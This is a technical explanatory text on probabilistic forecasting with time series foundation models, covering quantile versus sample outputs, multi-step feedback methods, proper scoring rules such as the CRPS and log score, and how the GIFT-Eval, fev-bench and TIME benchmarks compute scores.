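For each future step, the predicted probability that the value will be at or below y is the share of samples at or below y. With 100 independent samples, the share that falls below the true 0.9 quantile has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and halving this error takes four times as many samples. However, sampling also gives the user complete sample paths.

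### Why Chronos, Moirai and Toto moved to quantiles

Liu and colleagues, who developed Moirai, tested the change most directly. They started from the small version of Moirai 1 and changed one component at a time. The table shows the first four changes and the resulting errors on the GIFT-Eval benchmark, relative to a simple seasonal forecast. MASE measures the absolute error of the point forecast, and CRPS measures the quality of the whole distribution. Lower is better for both.

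| Change | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (Moirai 1 small) | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| Decoder-only network | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss instead of a mixture | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Branching on quantiles for long horizons | 0.736 | 0.533 |

Switching to quantile loss reduced MASE by 12%, more than any other single change, but it reduced CRPS by only 5%, while the new training data reduced CRPS by 10%. Liu and colleagues describe the switch as the largest single improvement overall, which is true only for MASE. Their abstract instead attributes most of the gains to the decoder-only network and the branching method, which their numbers do not support. The comparison also somewhat favors quantile loss, because it is close to what GIFT-Eval measures.

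Datadog replaced Toto's mixture of Student's t distributions with a quantile head in Toto 2 for stability. Khwaja and colleagues report that the mixture worked well at the size of Toto 1, which has 151 million parameters, but became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 2 has up to 2.5 billion parameters. Its 22-million-parameter version matches the accuracy of Toto 1, but the training data, optimizer and decoding method also changed, so this result can't be attributed to the quantile head alone.

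Chronos first changed its prediction method with Chronos-Bolt, which predicts quantiles for 64 steps at once instead of one token at a time. Chronos-2 extended this to 1,024 steps. Predicting many steps at once is faster, and the first report on Chronos-2 (Ansari et al., October 2025) gives median runtimes for many models on the 100 tasks of another benchmark, fev-bench.

| Model | Output | Median runtime (seconds) |
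|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantiles | 1.0 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 1.4 |
| Moirai 2 | Quantiles | 2.5 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 3.6 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 16.9 |
| COSMIC | Quantiles | 34.4 |
| Sundial | Samples | 35.6 |
| Toto 1 | Mixture | 90.7 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 305.5 |

Speed depends less on the type of head than on how often the network has to run. The five fastest models all predict quantiles, but so does COSMIC, which is about as slow as Sundial. Toto 1 needs up to 16 consecutive passes to forecast 1,024 steps, while Toto 2 needs only one because it predicts the whole horizon together. A parametric head could do this too. Moirai 2 is twice as fast as the large version of Moirai 1, but it is also about 30 times smaller.

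### Forecasting past the output window

For horizons longer than one output window, most models forecast one block at a time, as the first TimesFM did, and add something from each block's forecast to the context. What they add determines how much of the uncertainty is carried into later blocks.

Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0 feed back a single value for each step, the median or the mean. To see the effect, suppose each block is one step long, for simplicity, and a price starts at 100 and changes at each step by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If the model has learned this process perfectly, it forecasts the first step correctly, with an 80% interval from 87.2 to 112.8.

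For the second block, the correct distribution averages over everything that could have happened in the first:

F₂(y) = ∫ F(y | y₁) dF₁(y₁)

Feeding back the median m₁ replaces this average with the single term F(y | m₁). The loss of uncertainty is easy to see in the variance, which has two parts:

Var(Y₂) = E[Var(Y₂ | Y₁)] + Var(E[Y₂ | Y₁])

The first part is the new uncertainty from the second block, and the second part is the uncertainty carried over from the first. Here both are 100, so the correct variance is 200 and the standard deviation is 14.1. With the median in its context, the model treats the price after the first block as known to be 100. This removes the carried-over uncertainty, so the model repeats the interval from 87.2 to 112.8, while the correct interval runs from 81.9 to 118.1. The model's 80% interval therefore contains the outcome only 64% of the time, even though its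 forecast for each block is perfect given the context.

Moirai 2 uses branching to keep some of the uncertainty about the first block when it forecasts the second. It makes nine copies of the context and extends each with a different quantile of the first block. It then forecasts nine quantiles of the second block from each copy, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 values per step, and uses the nine quantiles of these pooled values as its forecast. Because these final quantiles come from a single pool, they cannot cross, but quantiles in the first block still can.

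In the price example, branching improves only slightly on median feedback. The 0.9 quantile of the 81 values is 113.7, up from 112.8, but the correct value is 118.1. The resulting 80% interval covers only 67% of outcomes, because the fixed grid leaves out the extremes of both blocks. No branch starts from a price above 112.8 or below 87.2, although the price falls outside this range 20% of the time, and no branch contributes a value beyond its own 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. The low coverage is consistent with the overconfidence that Adler and colleagues measured for branching in long forecasts.

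In a longer block, a branch that follows the 0.9 quantile at every step contains an unbroken run of high values, which looks like a lasting shift in level. Such a run is very unlikely in a series that only fluctuates around a constant, and it may make the model's next forecasts too high. The $t_0$ model uses a similar method with five branches, but less often, because it branches only after 1,024 steps.

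Toto 1 draws a random value from the predicted distribution for each step of the first block, adds these values to the context, draws again for the second block, and repeats the whole process many times. In the price example, the draws for the second block have the correct standard deviation of 14.1, apart from sampling noise. Unlike with branching, extreme prices after the first block appear as often as they should. However, because each step is drawn separately, the values within a longer block may not form a realistic sequence. Adler and colleagues also applied this method to quantile models, but they first had to turn the quantiles into a continuous distribution by linear interpolation.

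The better methods take more computation. To forecast 256 steps in blocks of 64, median feedback needs four runs of the network, branching on nine quantiles needs 1 + 3 × 9 = 28, and sampling 100 random paths needs 1 + 3 × 100 = 301. A graphics processor can handle many of these runs in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Avoiding feedback

TiRex and YingLong do not feed back any forecasts. TiRex treats the future as missing data, as *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, so that errors in early predictions cannot spread to later ones. To prepare the model for this, its developers hid runs of consecutive patches during training, a technique called contiguous patch masking. *HART* (2026), which adopts the technique for another model, describes the procedure:

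1. Choose a group size at random and divide the series into groups of that many patches.
2. Choose a masking probability at random and hide each group with that probability.
3. Replace the hidden patches with placeholders and train the model to predict their values.

When forecasting, the model receives the context followed by placeholders for the whole horizon. A transformer such as Toto 2 can fill them all in one pass. YingLong reads the whole sequence in both directions and forecasts more steps than the user requested, so its predictions for the requested steps can use its internal representation of the later ones.

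A direct forecast keeps the inherited uncertainty because the model learns to predict the second block without seeing the first. During training, the pinball loss compares the predicted quantiles for the second block with real outcomes, so the model learns the best quantiles given only the context. In the price example, the best 0.9 quantile is 118.1.

But this works reliably only for horizons that resemble those in training. TiRex's developers hid groups of up to 5 patches (160 steps), while Khwaja and colleagues found that groups of up to 16 (512 steps) worked best for Toto 2. Both models use patches of 32 steps, and neighboring groups can form longer gaps. In practice, models do forecast somewhat further than they were trained to. *TiRex-2* (2026) trained its model on a horizon of 512 steps and tested it on up to 1,056. Longer gaps also have a drawback in training because, as *Timestral*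 points out, the hidden patches are then missing from the context of every later forecast in the same series.

Toto 2 generally remained stable for up to about 768 steps in tests on synthetic signals. For longer horizons, Khwaja and colleagues offer a mode that forecasts in blocks and feeds the median of each block back to the model as input. This keeps the forecast from drifting but discards the uncertainty from earlier blocks, as in the price example. They acknowledge that classical statistical models still have an advantage here, because their intervals widen appropriately with the horizon when the model fits the data.

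## Which scoring rules reward an honest distribution?

A single outcome is weak evidence about a predictive distribution. If a model gives demand of 120 a probability of one-third and demand then comes to 100, the forecast may still have been correct. Forecasters therefore score many forecasts and average the results. They use a scoring rule, a formula S(F, y) that assigns a number to a predictive distribution F and an outcome y. Lower scores are better for all the rules below.

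Suppose the outcome Y follows a distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than G itself:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every forecast F

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when the outcome follows a distribution G, G is the only forecast with the lowest expected score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) uses this definition, following Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Under such a rule, forecasters who believe that the outcome follows G can minimize the score they expect only by reporting G, even if their belief is wrong.

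### How a score can reward misreporting

A simple way to score a model that generates samples is the average distance between the samples and the outcome, E|X − y|, where X is a random draw from the forecast. Suppose a product's weekly demand is 80, 100 or 120, each with probability 1/3, and a forecaster knows this. If she reports the true distribution, there are nine equally likely pairs of draw and outcome, of which three are equal, four are 20 apart and two are 40 apart, so her expected score is 160/9 = 17.78. If she instead reports that demand will certainly be 100, her score is 0 with probability 1/3 and 20 otherwise, which averages 13.33. Lower is better, so she gets a better score by reporting a false distribution, which makes the score improper. Training a model to minimize it would teach the model to predict the median with no uncertainty.

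Scoring forecasts by coverage alone also encourages misreporting. Someone who knows nothing about the product can reach exactly 80% coverage by giving an interval from zero to a billion in four weeks out of five and an interval of negative values in the fifth. A score based only on the interval's width would favor a width of zero. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) presents a benchmark for models of tabular data, in which each row is a separate case instead of a point in a time series. It reports coverage and sharpness as diagnostics to read alongside proper scores.

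Some rules, such as the squared error of the forecast's mean, are proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting the distribution, but she doesn't worsen it either if the mean is right. In the demand example, the true distribution, a forecast of 100 with certainty, and a forecast that gives 0 and 200 a probability of one-half each all have a mean of 100, so all three have an expected squared error of 266.67.

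### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) corrects the average distance by subtracting half the distance between two independent draws, X and X′, from the forecast:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Two draws from the true demand distribution are 17.78 apart on average, so forecasting that distribution gives an expected CRPS of 17.78 − 8.89 = 8.89. Two draws from a forecast of 100 with certainty are always equal, so nothing is subtracted and the score stays at 13.33, which is now worse than the honest forecast's score. Subtracting the full average distance instead of half would let a forecaster lower the score without limit by spreading the probability evenly over an ever wider range.

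This form needs only draws from the forecast, so it suits models that generate samples. An equivalent form uses the cumulative distribution function:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. For each z, we take the difference between the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z and this indicator, and square it. The result is the Brier score for the event y ≤ z, and the CRPS adds up these scores over all values of z. In the demand example, the true F is 1/3 between 80 and 100 and 2/3 between 100 and 120.

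| Outcome | Part from 80 to 100 | Part from 100 to 120 | CRPS of the true distribution | CRPS of 100 with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | (1/3 − 1)² × 20 = 8.89 | (2/3 − 1)² × 20 = 2.22 | 11.11 | 20 |
| 100 | (1/3 − 0)² × 20 = 2.22 | (2/3 − 1)² × 20 = 2.22 | 4.44 | 0 |
| 120 | (1/3 − 0)² × 20 = 2.22 | (2/3 − 0)² × 20 = 8.89 | 11.11 | 20 |
| Average | | | 8.89 | 13.33 |

The forecast of 100 scores better whenever demand is 100, which happens in a third of the weeks. Propriety concerns expected scores, so a worse forecast can still score better by luck when there are few outcomes. Over ten weeks, the forecast of 100 has the lower total score only if demand is 100 in at least seven of them, which has a probability of about 2%.

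The last column contains ordinary absolute errors. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value a, F jumps from 0 to 1 at a. The squared gap is then 1 between a and the outcome and 0 everywhere else, so the CRPS equals |y − a|. The CRPS therefore puts point forecasts and distributions on the same scale, in the units of the data. For the warehouse's spare part, with demand of 0 (probability 0.6) or 100 (probability 0.4), the expected CRPS is 24 for the true distribution, 40 for the median alone and 48 for the mean alone.

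The integral also shows why the CRPS is strictly proper. At a threshold z, the event "Y is at or below z" has the true probability G(z), and the expected squared gap is

G(z) · (1 − G(z)) + (F(z) − G(z))²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second term is never negative, and its integral is zero only if F and G agree. In the demand example, the first term integrates to 8.89, the lowest possible expected score. The forecast of 100 adds (1/3)² × 20 on each side of 100, or 4.44 in total, which again gives an expected score of 13.33. The argument requires distributions with a finite mean, since the score could otherwise be infinite.

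A third form uses the pinball loss, the lopsided absolute error whose best forecast is a chosen quantile. Writing ρ for the pinball loss and Q(τ) for the forecast's τ quantile,

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ ρ(Q(τ), y) dτ, over all levels τ from 0 to 1

If demand is 80, the quantiles up to level 1/3 are also 80 and have no loss. The quantiles of 100, from level 1/3 to 2/3, contribute 3.33 to the integral, and the quantiles of 120 contribute 2.22. Doubling the sum gives 11.11, as in the table. We double it because the pinball loss at the median is half the absolute error. Leaving out the factor of 2 would halve every score but wouldn't change any ranking.

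In this third form, the CRPS integrates the pinball loss over all quantile levels. A quantile model minimizes the sum of pinball losses at a few levels, so its training resembles training on the CRPS.

### The log score

The log score is the negative log-likelihood that parametric models minimize in training. It is −log f(y) for a forecast with density f, and −log p(y) for a forecast that gives separate values a probability p. In the demand example, the true distribution has a log score of log 3 = 1.10 every week. If the forecaster reports 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 instead, her expected score rises to 1.16. In general, misreporting increases the expected score by

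Σ g(y) · log(g(y) / p(y))

where g is the true probability and p the reported one. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the log score is strictly proper too.

The log score and the CRPS differ most when something happens that the forecaster thought almost impossible. Suppose the forecaster assigns too little probability to a demand of 120 and splits the rest equally between 80 and 100.

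| Probability given to 120 | Expected log score | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (correct) | 1.10 | 8.89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.77 | 11.65 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.07 | 11.67 |
| 0 | Infinite | 11.67 |

The log score has no upper limit, and a single outcome with a forecast probability of zero makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares several probability forecasts of solar flares, and one of them has an infinite mean log score. An analyst can replace each zero with a small positive number to get a finite average, but the average then depends on that number. In the demand example, the average is 2.77 if the number is one in a thousand and 5.07 if it is one in a million.

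The CRPS has the opposite weakness. It barely distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from zero, because it squares the gaps between cumulative probabilities, which are small in the tail. The spare part with rare large orders, for example, has a demand of 0 with probability 0.6, 100 with probability 0.35 and 1,000 with probability 0.05. The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 66.75. A forecast that omits the large orders, giving 0 a probability of 0.6 and 100 a probability of 0.4, has an expected CRPS of 69.00, only 3% higher. But if each missing part costs 99 and each surplus part costs 1, a planner using the true distribution would stock 1,000 parts, at an expected cost of 915. A planner using the other forecast would stock 100, at an expected cost of 4,515, almost five times as much. Versions of the CRPS that put more weight on high or low quantiles reduce this problem but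 do not remove it.

The log score requires a density or a probability for the exact outcome, which a list of quantiles, a set of samples or a point forecast does not provide. It therefore cannot be computed for Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 or Sundial in their original form. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) list wider applicability as one of the advantages of the CRPS. They also note that the CRPS is the usual choice in meteorology and renewable energy, while the log score is more popular in econometrics and machine learning.

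When a score requires a density, *ScoringBench*, by Landsgesell and colleagues, builds one from quantiles by interpolating the cumulative distribution function and dividing it into bins of equal width. The score then depends partly on this conversion. For the first spare part, halving the width of the bin around zero leaves the model's forecast unchanged but improves the log score in every week without demand, just as narrowing a mixture's peak does.

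### The interval score

Many users look only at a prediction interval, and the interval score applies to exactly that. For an interval from l to u that should miss the outcome with probability α, it is the width, u − l, plus a penalty for a miss:

- (2/α) · (l − y) if the outcome is below the interval,
- (2/α) · (y − u) if the outcome is above it.

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. For a 99% interval, each unit adds 200. In the demand example, the correct 80% interval runs from 80 to 120. It is 40 wide and always contains the outcome, so its score is always 40. An interval from 90 to 110 is 20 narrower, but the outcome falls 10 units outside it in two-thirds of the weeks, which raises the expected score to 86.67. A zero-width interval at 100 has an expected score of 133.33. An interval from 70 to 130 also always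 contains the outcome, but its extra width raises the score to 60.

The interval score is proper because it equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two endpoints, so the best endpoints are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. It is not strictly proper, because it depends only on the forecast's values for these two quantiles. A forecast that gives 80 and 120 a probability of one-half each, and so rules out 100, also has an 80% interval from 80 to 120 and a score of 40. Its expected CRPS is worse, at 10.00 instead of 8.89.

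The CRPS and the interval score compare a forecast with one outcome at a time. To evaluate complete future paths, Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend joint scores such as the energy score, which generalizes the CRPS to several dimensions.

### When proper rules disagree

All strictly proper rules have the same best forecast, the true distribution. They need not agree on how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and two forecasters know its center but not its spread. One reports half the true standard deviation and the other reports double. For a reported standard deviation s, the expected CRPS is

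(√(2(1 + s²)) − s) / √π

and the expected log score is log s + 1/(2s²) plus a constant.

| Reported standard deviation | Actual coverage of the 90% interval | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.610 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 0.564 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.656 | 1.74 |

The overconfident forecaster has the better CRPS, and the underconfident one has the better log score. These are expected scores, so more data would not resolve this disagreement. The two rules penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently, so the better forecaster depends on which error matters more to the user.

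Landsgesell and colleagues constructed a similar case with point forecasts of the curve sin x between −3 and 3. One forecaster is always 0.1 too high. Another is 2 too high between −0.2 and 0.2 and exactly right everywhere else. They scored both with a family of strictly proper rules that raises the distances in the sample form of the CRPS to a power β between 0 and 2. The forecaster with the large local error ranks first at β = 0.2, which gives large errors less weight, but second at β = 1.073. The order changes at a β of about 0.9. Under the ordinary CRPS, where β is 1, the forecaster with the constant error therefore does better, with a score of 0.10 against 0.13.

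The best recent evidence on how often the choice of scoring rule matters for real models comes from tabular models, not time series models. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell and colleagues ranked 51 models on 101 regression datasets. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that predicts quantiles, had a better mean rank on the CRPS than NGBoost, which predicts a normal distribution (36.6 against 39.8). NGBoost ranked better on the score for 90% intervals (36.7 against 40.9). Both gaps are well below the roughly eight ranks that the study's significance test requires for a comparison of this size, so the reversal could be chance.

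The top of the ranking was more stable. EXAONE Tabular came first and TabPFN-3 second on the CRPS, the interval score and the squared error of the mean. Landsgesell and colleagues emphasize that rankings shift with the rule, and they do among the middle and lower places, but the best model was the same on all three measures. Scoring rules can disagree much more elsewhere. The paper cites a 2013 study of classification by Merkle and Steyvers, in which rankings by the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15.

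Training a model on one proper rule does not guarantee that it will score best under that rule. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned a tabular model, RealTabPFN, separately on many scoring rules. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every β they tested, while versions trained with a larger β did not consistently score best at the β used to train them. In the *ScoringBench* results, the tuned version with the best mean rank on the CRPS had been trained on a different rule, which replaces the squared gap in the integral with a logarithmic penalty, but the differences between these versions were tiny. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the training objective interacts with the length of training, the size of the model and its settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes.

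*ScoringBench* recommends reporting several proper scores and choosing the decisive one based on the application. This extends Gneiting's advice on point forecasts to whole distributions.

### Splitting the CRPS into calibration and resolution

A mean CRPS is a single number, and two models can reach the same number for different reasons. Arnold and colleagues therefore divide it into three parts:

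mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who gives the overall distribution of the outcomes every time. It depends only on the data and measures how hard they are to predict without further information. The analyst obtains the other two parts by recalibrating the forecasts after the fact, replacing each one with the distribution of the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. Miscalibration is how much this improves the score. Discrimination, which older work calls resolution, is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the overall distribution. It is high if the forecasts separate situations that have different outcomes.

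For example, suppose half of all weeks are quiet, with demand of 80, 100 or 120, and half are busy, with demand of 180, 200 or 220. The three values are equally likely within each kind of week. The uncertainty is 29.44, whoever makes the forecast.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct three values for each kind of week | 0 | 20.56 | 8.89 |
| 100 in quiet weeks and 200 in busy weeks, with certainty | 4.44 | 20.56 | 13.33 |
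| All six values with equal probability, every week | 0 | 0 | 29.44 |

A forecaster who always predicts all six values is perfectly calibrated, since each value occurs exactly as often as predicted. The forecaster who predicts only 100 or 200 claims to be certain and is wrong two-thirds of the time. Yet the second forecaster's CRPS is less than half as high, because knowing whether a week is busy improves the score far more here than stating the remaining uncertainty correctly.

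With real data, it is hard to decide which forecasts to group together, because a modern model almost never gives exactly the same distribution twice. If every forecast forms its own group, recalibration replaces each one with the single outcome that followed. The recalibrated score is then zero, and the entire CRPS counts as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues avoid this by requiring recalibration to preserve the order of the forecasts. If one predictive distribution is at least as high as another at every quantile, it must remain so after recalibration. Among all recalibrated distributions that satisfy this condition, they choose those with the lowest mean CRPS.

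For forecasts of the next day's rain at Frankfurt airport, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by running 52 simulations, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm. The method splits this score into a miscalibration of 0.34 mm plus an uncertainty of 1.21 mm, minus a discrimination of 0.80 mm. Recalibration would therefore have cut the score almost in half, to 0.41 mm. This probably overstates what a correction could achieve in practice, because the method fits the recalibrated forecasts to the same outcomes it then uses to score them.

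Miscalibration also depends on how the analyst defines it. For the same rain forecasts, three other CRPS splits gave miscalibrations of 0.08, 0.16 and 0.18. Arnold and colleagues prove that splits based on separate thresholds or separate quantile levels can never give more miscalibration than their method, because such splits check less of each distribution at a time. A reported miscalibration is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the method.

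The split can explain patterns that the total does not show. For rain forecasts in four cities, the mean CRPS rose as the horizon grew from one day to five. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to falling discrimination, so a higher CRPS at longer horizons does not by itself mean that the probabilities are less reliable. The original simulations distinguished wet days from dry ones very well but were poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the total. Those that assume a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible ones were better calibrated. Monte Carlo dropout also discriminated well but was poorly calibrated in eight standard regression tasks. This technique runs a neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats the variation in its outputs as uncertainty.

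### Is the CRPS biased towards sharpness?

Adler and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Chung and colleagues, argue that the CRPS and related scores can be "biased towards sharpness and accuracy". In their example from blood glucose measurements, ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had the lowest weighted quantile loss, a common stand-in for the CRPS. But it was not the best calibrated model in a direct comparison of predicted and observed frequencies. They also found that the weighted quantile loss closely followed the error of the point forecasts.

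A low CRPS does not establish calibration. Suppose one model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and its predicted distributions are perfectly calibrated. A second model has better information, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.9, but its predicted distributions have a standard deviation of 0.45. Its 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes. Its expected CRPS is still lower than the calibrated model's, at 0.549 compared with 0.564, because its 10% advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for intervals half as wide as they should be.

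The correlation between the CRPS and point accuracy does not indicate a defect, however. For perfectly calibrated normal forecasts, the expected CRPS is always 71% of the expected absolute error of the median, so both measures would rank such forecasters in the same order when they have different information. The CRPS measures overall forecast quality, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of calibration alone in the glucose example.

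The CRPS is strictly proper, so forecasters who report a narrower distribution than the one they believe in worsen their expected score. The word "biased" is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can increase it by shrinking the intervals, whereas discrimination also depends on the outcomes. In the example with quiet and busy weeks, replacing each correct distribution with a single value makes the forecasts as sharp as possible, but it doesn't improve discrimination and raises the CRPS from 8.89 to 13.33.

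In the table of normal forecasts, halving the standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 8%, while doubling it raises the score by 16%. The CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence less than underconfidence when the errors have the same ratio, whereas the log score does the opposite. The CRPS ordering reverses when the errors have the same absolute size. If the true standard deviation is 1, reporting 0.5 adds 0.046 to the expected CRPS, while reporting 1.5 adds only 0.028. These asymmetries give an honest forecaster no reason to misreport, but they affect which of two miscalibrated models scores better.

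## How do public benchmarks compute their scores?

Most recent comparisons of time series foundation models use one of three public benchmarks. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) comes from Salesforce, which also develops Moirai. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) comes mainly from Amazon, which develops Chronos. The newest, *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), comes from a group that includes two employees of Datadog, which develops Toto.

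A task in these benchmarks is a dataset paired with a forecast horizon. The model forecasts several test windows near the end of each series, and the benchmark compares these forecasts with the observed values.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Point score | Percentage error, later MASE | MASE | MASE |
| Probabilistic score | Weighted quantile loss | Scaled quantile loss | Weighted quantile loss |
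| Quantile levels | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Baseline | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive | Seasonal naive |
| Summary over tasks | Geometric mean, average rank | Skill score, win rate | Geometric mean, average rank |

GIFT-Eval and TIME label their probabilistic score "CRPS", although it is an approximation based on nine quantiles.

### Putting errors on a common scale

Sales and electricity loads have different units, so averaging their raw errors would be meaningless. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error over the horizon by the average seasonal change in the past:

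MASE = mean |y_t − ŷ_t| / mean |y_t − y_{t−m}|

Here ŷ is the point forecast and m is the number of steps in a season, such as 12 for monthly data. The denominator is the past error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

The warehouse's spare part has a weekly demand of 0 (probability 0.6) or 100 (probability 0.4), independent from week to week. Demand in two different weeks differs by 100 with probability 0.48, so the MASE denominator is about 48. A model that always forecasts 0 has an average error of 40 and a MASE of 0.83, which is better than the seasonal naive forecast's MASE of 1.

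For the probabilistic score, the benchmarks double the pinball loss at each of the nine levels. The average over the levels is 26.67 units for the true distribution of the spare part. The weighted quantile loss divides this average by 40, the average size of the actual values, to get 0.67. The scaled quantile loss divides it by 48, as MASE does, to get 0.56. Shchur and colleagues' formula adds up the nine losses instead of averaging them, but the extra factor of nine cancels when they compare a model with the baseline.

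The choice of divisor matters when a dataset mixes large and small series. Suppose the warehouse also stocks a part that sells only in bulk, with demand of either 0 or 10,000 at the same probabilities as before. One model gives the true distribution for the small part and copies the seasonal naive forecast for the large one, and another model does the reverse. The table shows each model's total loss relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast, treated as a single number.

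| True distribution for | Weighted quantile loss | Scaled quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| The small part only | 0.996 | 0.78 |
| The large part only | 0.560 | 0.78 |

The weighted loss suits a company that cares about the total number of units. Shchur and colleagues prefer the scaled loss because it treats every series as equally important.

### From task scores to a ranking

Some tasks are much harder than others, so all three benchmarks divide a model's score on each task by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task. They then combine these ratios with a geometric mean, in which a ratio of 2 and a ratio of ½ cancel out. GIFT-Eval adopted this method, along with MASE, after its paper appeared, according to the file history of its leaderboard, *GIFT-Eval*, on the Hugging Face platform. The skill score in fev-bench is 1 minus the geometric mean:

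skill = 1 − (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_R)^(1/R)

where r is the ratio on each of R tasks, limited to between 0.01 and 100. A skill score of 47% means that the model's loss is typically 47% below the baseline's.

The weighted quantile loss divides by the size of the actual values. In Aksu and colleagues' formula, this divisor is the same for the model and the baseline, so it cancels when the model's score is divided by the baseline's. In TIME, Qiao and colleagues average the scores of separate windows before they take the ratio, so the divisor does not cancel, and windows with low actual values count for more.

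The quality of the baseline's distribution also affects the ratios. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) lists GIFT-Eval results in which the first TimesFM had a MASE 8% worse than the seasonal naive forecast's but a probabilistic score 32% better. The different weighting of series may explain part of this gap. The rest is probably because the seasonal naive forecast has poor quantiles, which makes it easier to beat on the probabilistic score than on MASE.

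The benchmarks also rank the models on each task and average the ranks. The win rate in fev-bench, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, contains the same information. With M models,

win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Neither measure accounts for the size of a win. In fev-bench, the classical method AutoETS had a slightly higher probabilistic win rate than the boosted-tree model LightGBM (33.0% against 31.8%). But its skill score was much lower (−26.8% against 21.0%) because its forecasts were occasionally very wrong.

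A model's rank also depends on which other models are included. In Qiao and colleagues' first TIME results, Chronos-2 had the best average probabilistic rank of 12 models, at 2.32. Three months later, Khwaja and colleagues reported a rank of 4.03 for the same model, behind three sizes of their own Toto 2.

Weighting every task equally gives more weight to the kinds of data that appear in more tasks. In TIME, 39 of the 98 tasks use measurements from Australia's Integrated Marine Observing System, at various frequencies and horizons. TIME's ranking changed when Qiao and colleagues averaged over individual variables instead of tasks, and they leave open which is better. By contrast, the fev-bench ranking remained nearly identical when Shchur and colleagues gave each of seven fields, or each of six frequency groups, the same total weight.

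Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to find out which differences between models might be due to chance. They randomly draw 100 tasks with replacement from the benchmark's 100 and compare two models on this sample. They repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Under this test, Chronos-2 was clearly better than the other models in their paper, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate.

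For two equally good models and 100 independent tasks, the interval for the win rate would be about 20 percentage points wide. But the tasks are not fully independent. Fifteen come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and four use the same electricity-transformer data at different frequencies. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### How a single number gets a probabilistic score

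When Aksu and colleagues could not give a conventional deep learning model a probabilistic output, they treated its point forecast a as a single sample, so all nine quantiles equal a. If the outcome y is above a, the doubled pinball loss at level τ is 2τ · (y − a). The average of 2τ over the nine levels is 1, so the average loss is y − a. Similarly, the average loss is a − y if y is below a. The probabilistic score of a point forecast is therefore its absolute error.

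This is the correct way to score a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, and the exact CRPS gives the same result, but it puts point models at a large disadvantage. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect median forecast scores 0.798, while the nine quantiles of the true distribution score 0.617. To reach the same score as a perfectly calibrated model, a point model would need errors about 23% smaller than that model's.

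All nine pretrained models in Shchur and colleagues' results and all 12 in Qiao and colleagues' produce quantiles or samples, so neither comparison included a pretrained model that gives only point forecasts. A developer entering such a model would have to supply all nine quantiles, and repeating the point forecast for each one would have the same effect as in GIFT-Eval.

TIME treats the first version of TimesFM as a quantile model, using its experimental quantiles, which Google had not calibrated. The model ranked tenth of 12 on MASE but last on the probabilistic score, which is consistent with poor quantiles.

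### What nine deciles leave out

The exact CRPS averages the doubled pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1. The nine deciles omit both ends of this range, where a good forecast has a small loss, so their average is higher. When the forecast is the true normal distribution, the decile average is 0.617 and the exact CRPS is 0.564. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change any ranking, but the omission also affects how much each kind of mistake adds to the score.

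| Reported standard deviation (true value 1) | Exact CRPS | Decile score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 (+8%) | 0.657 (+6%) |
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.617 |
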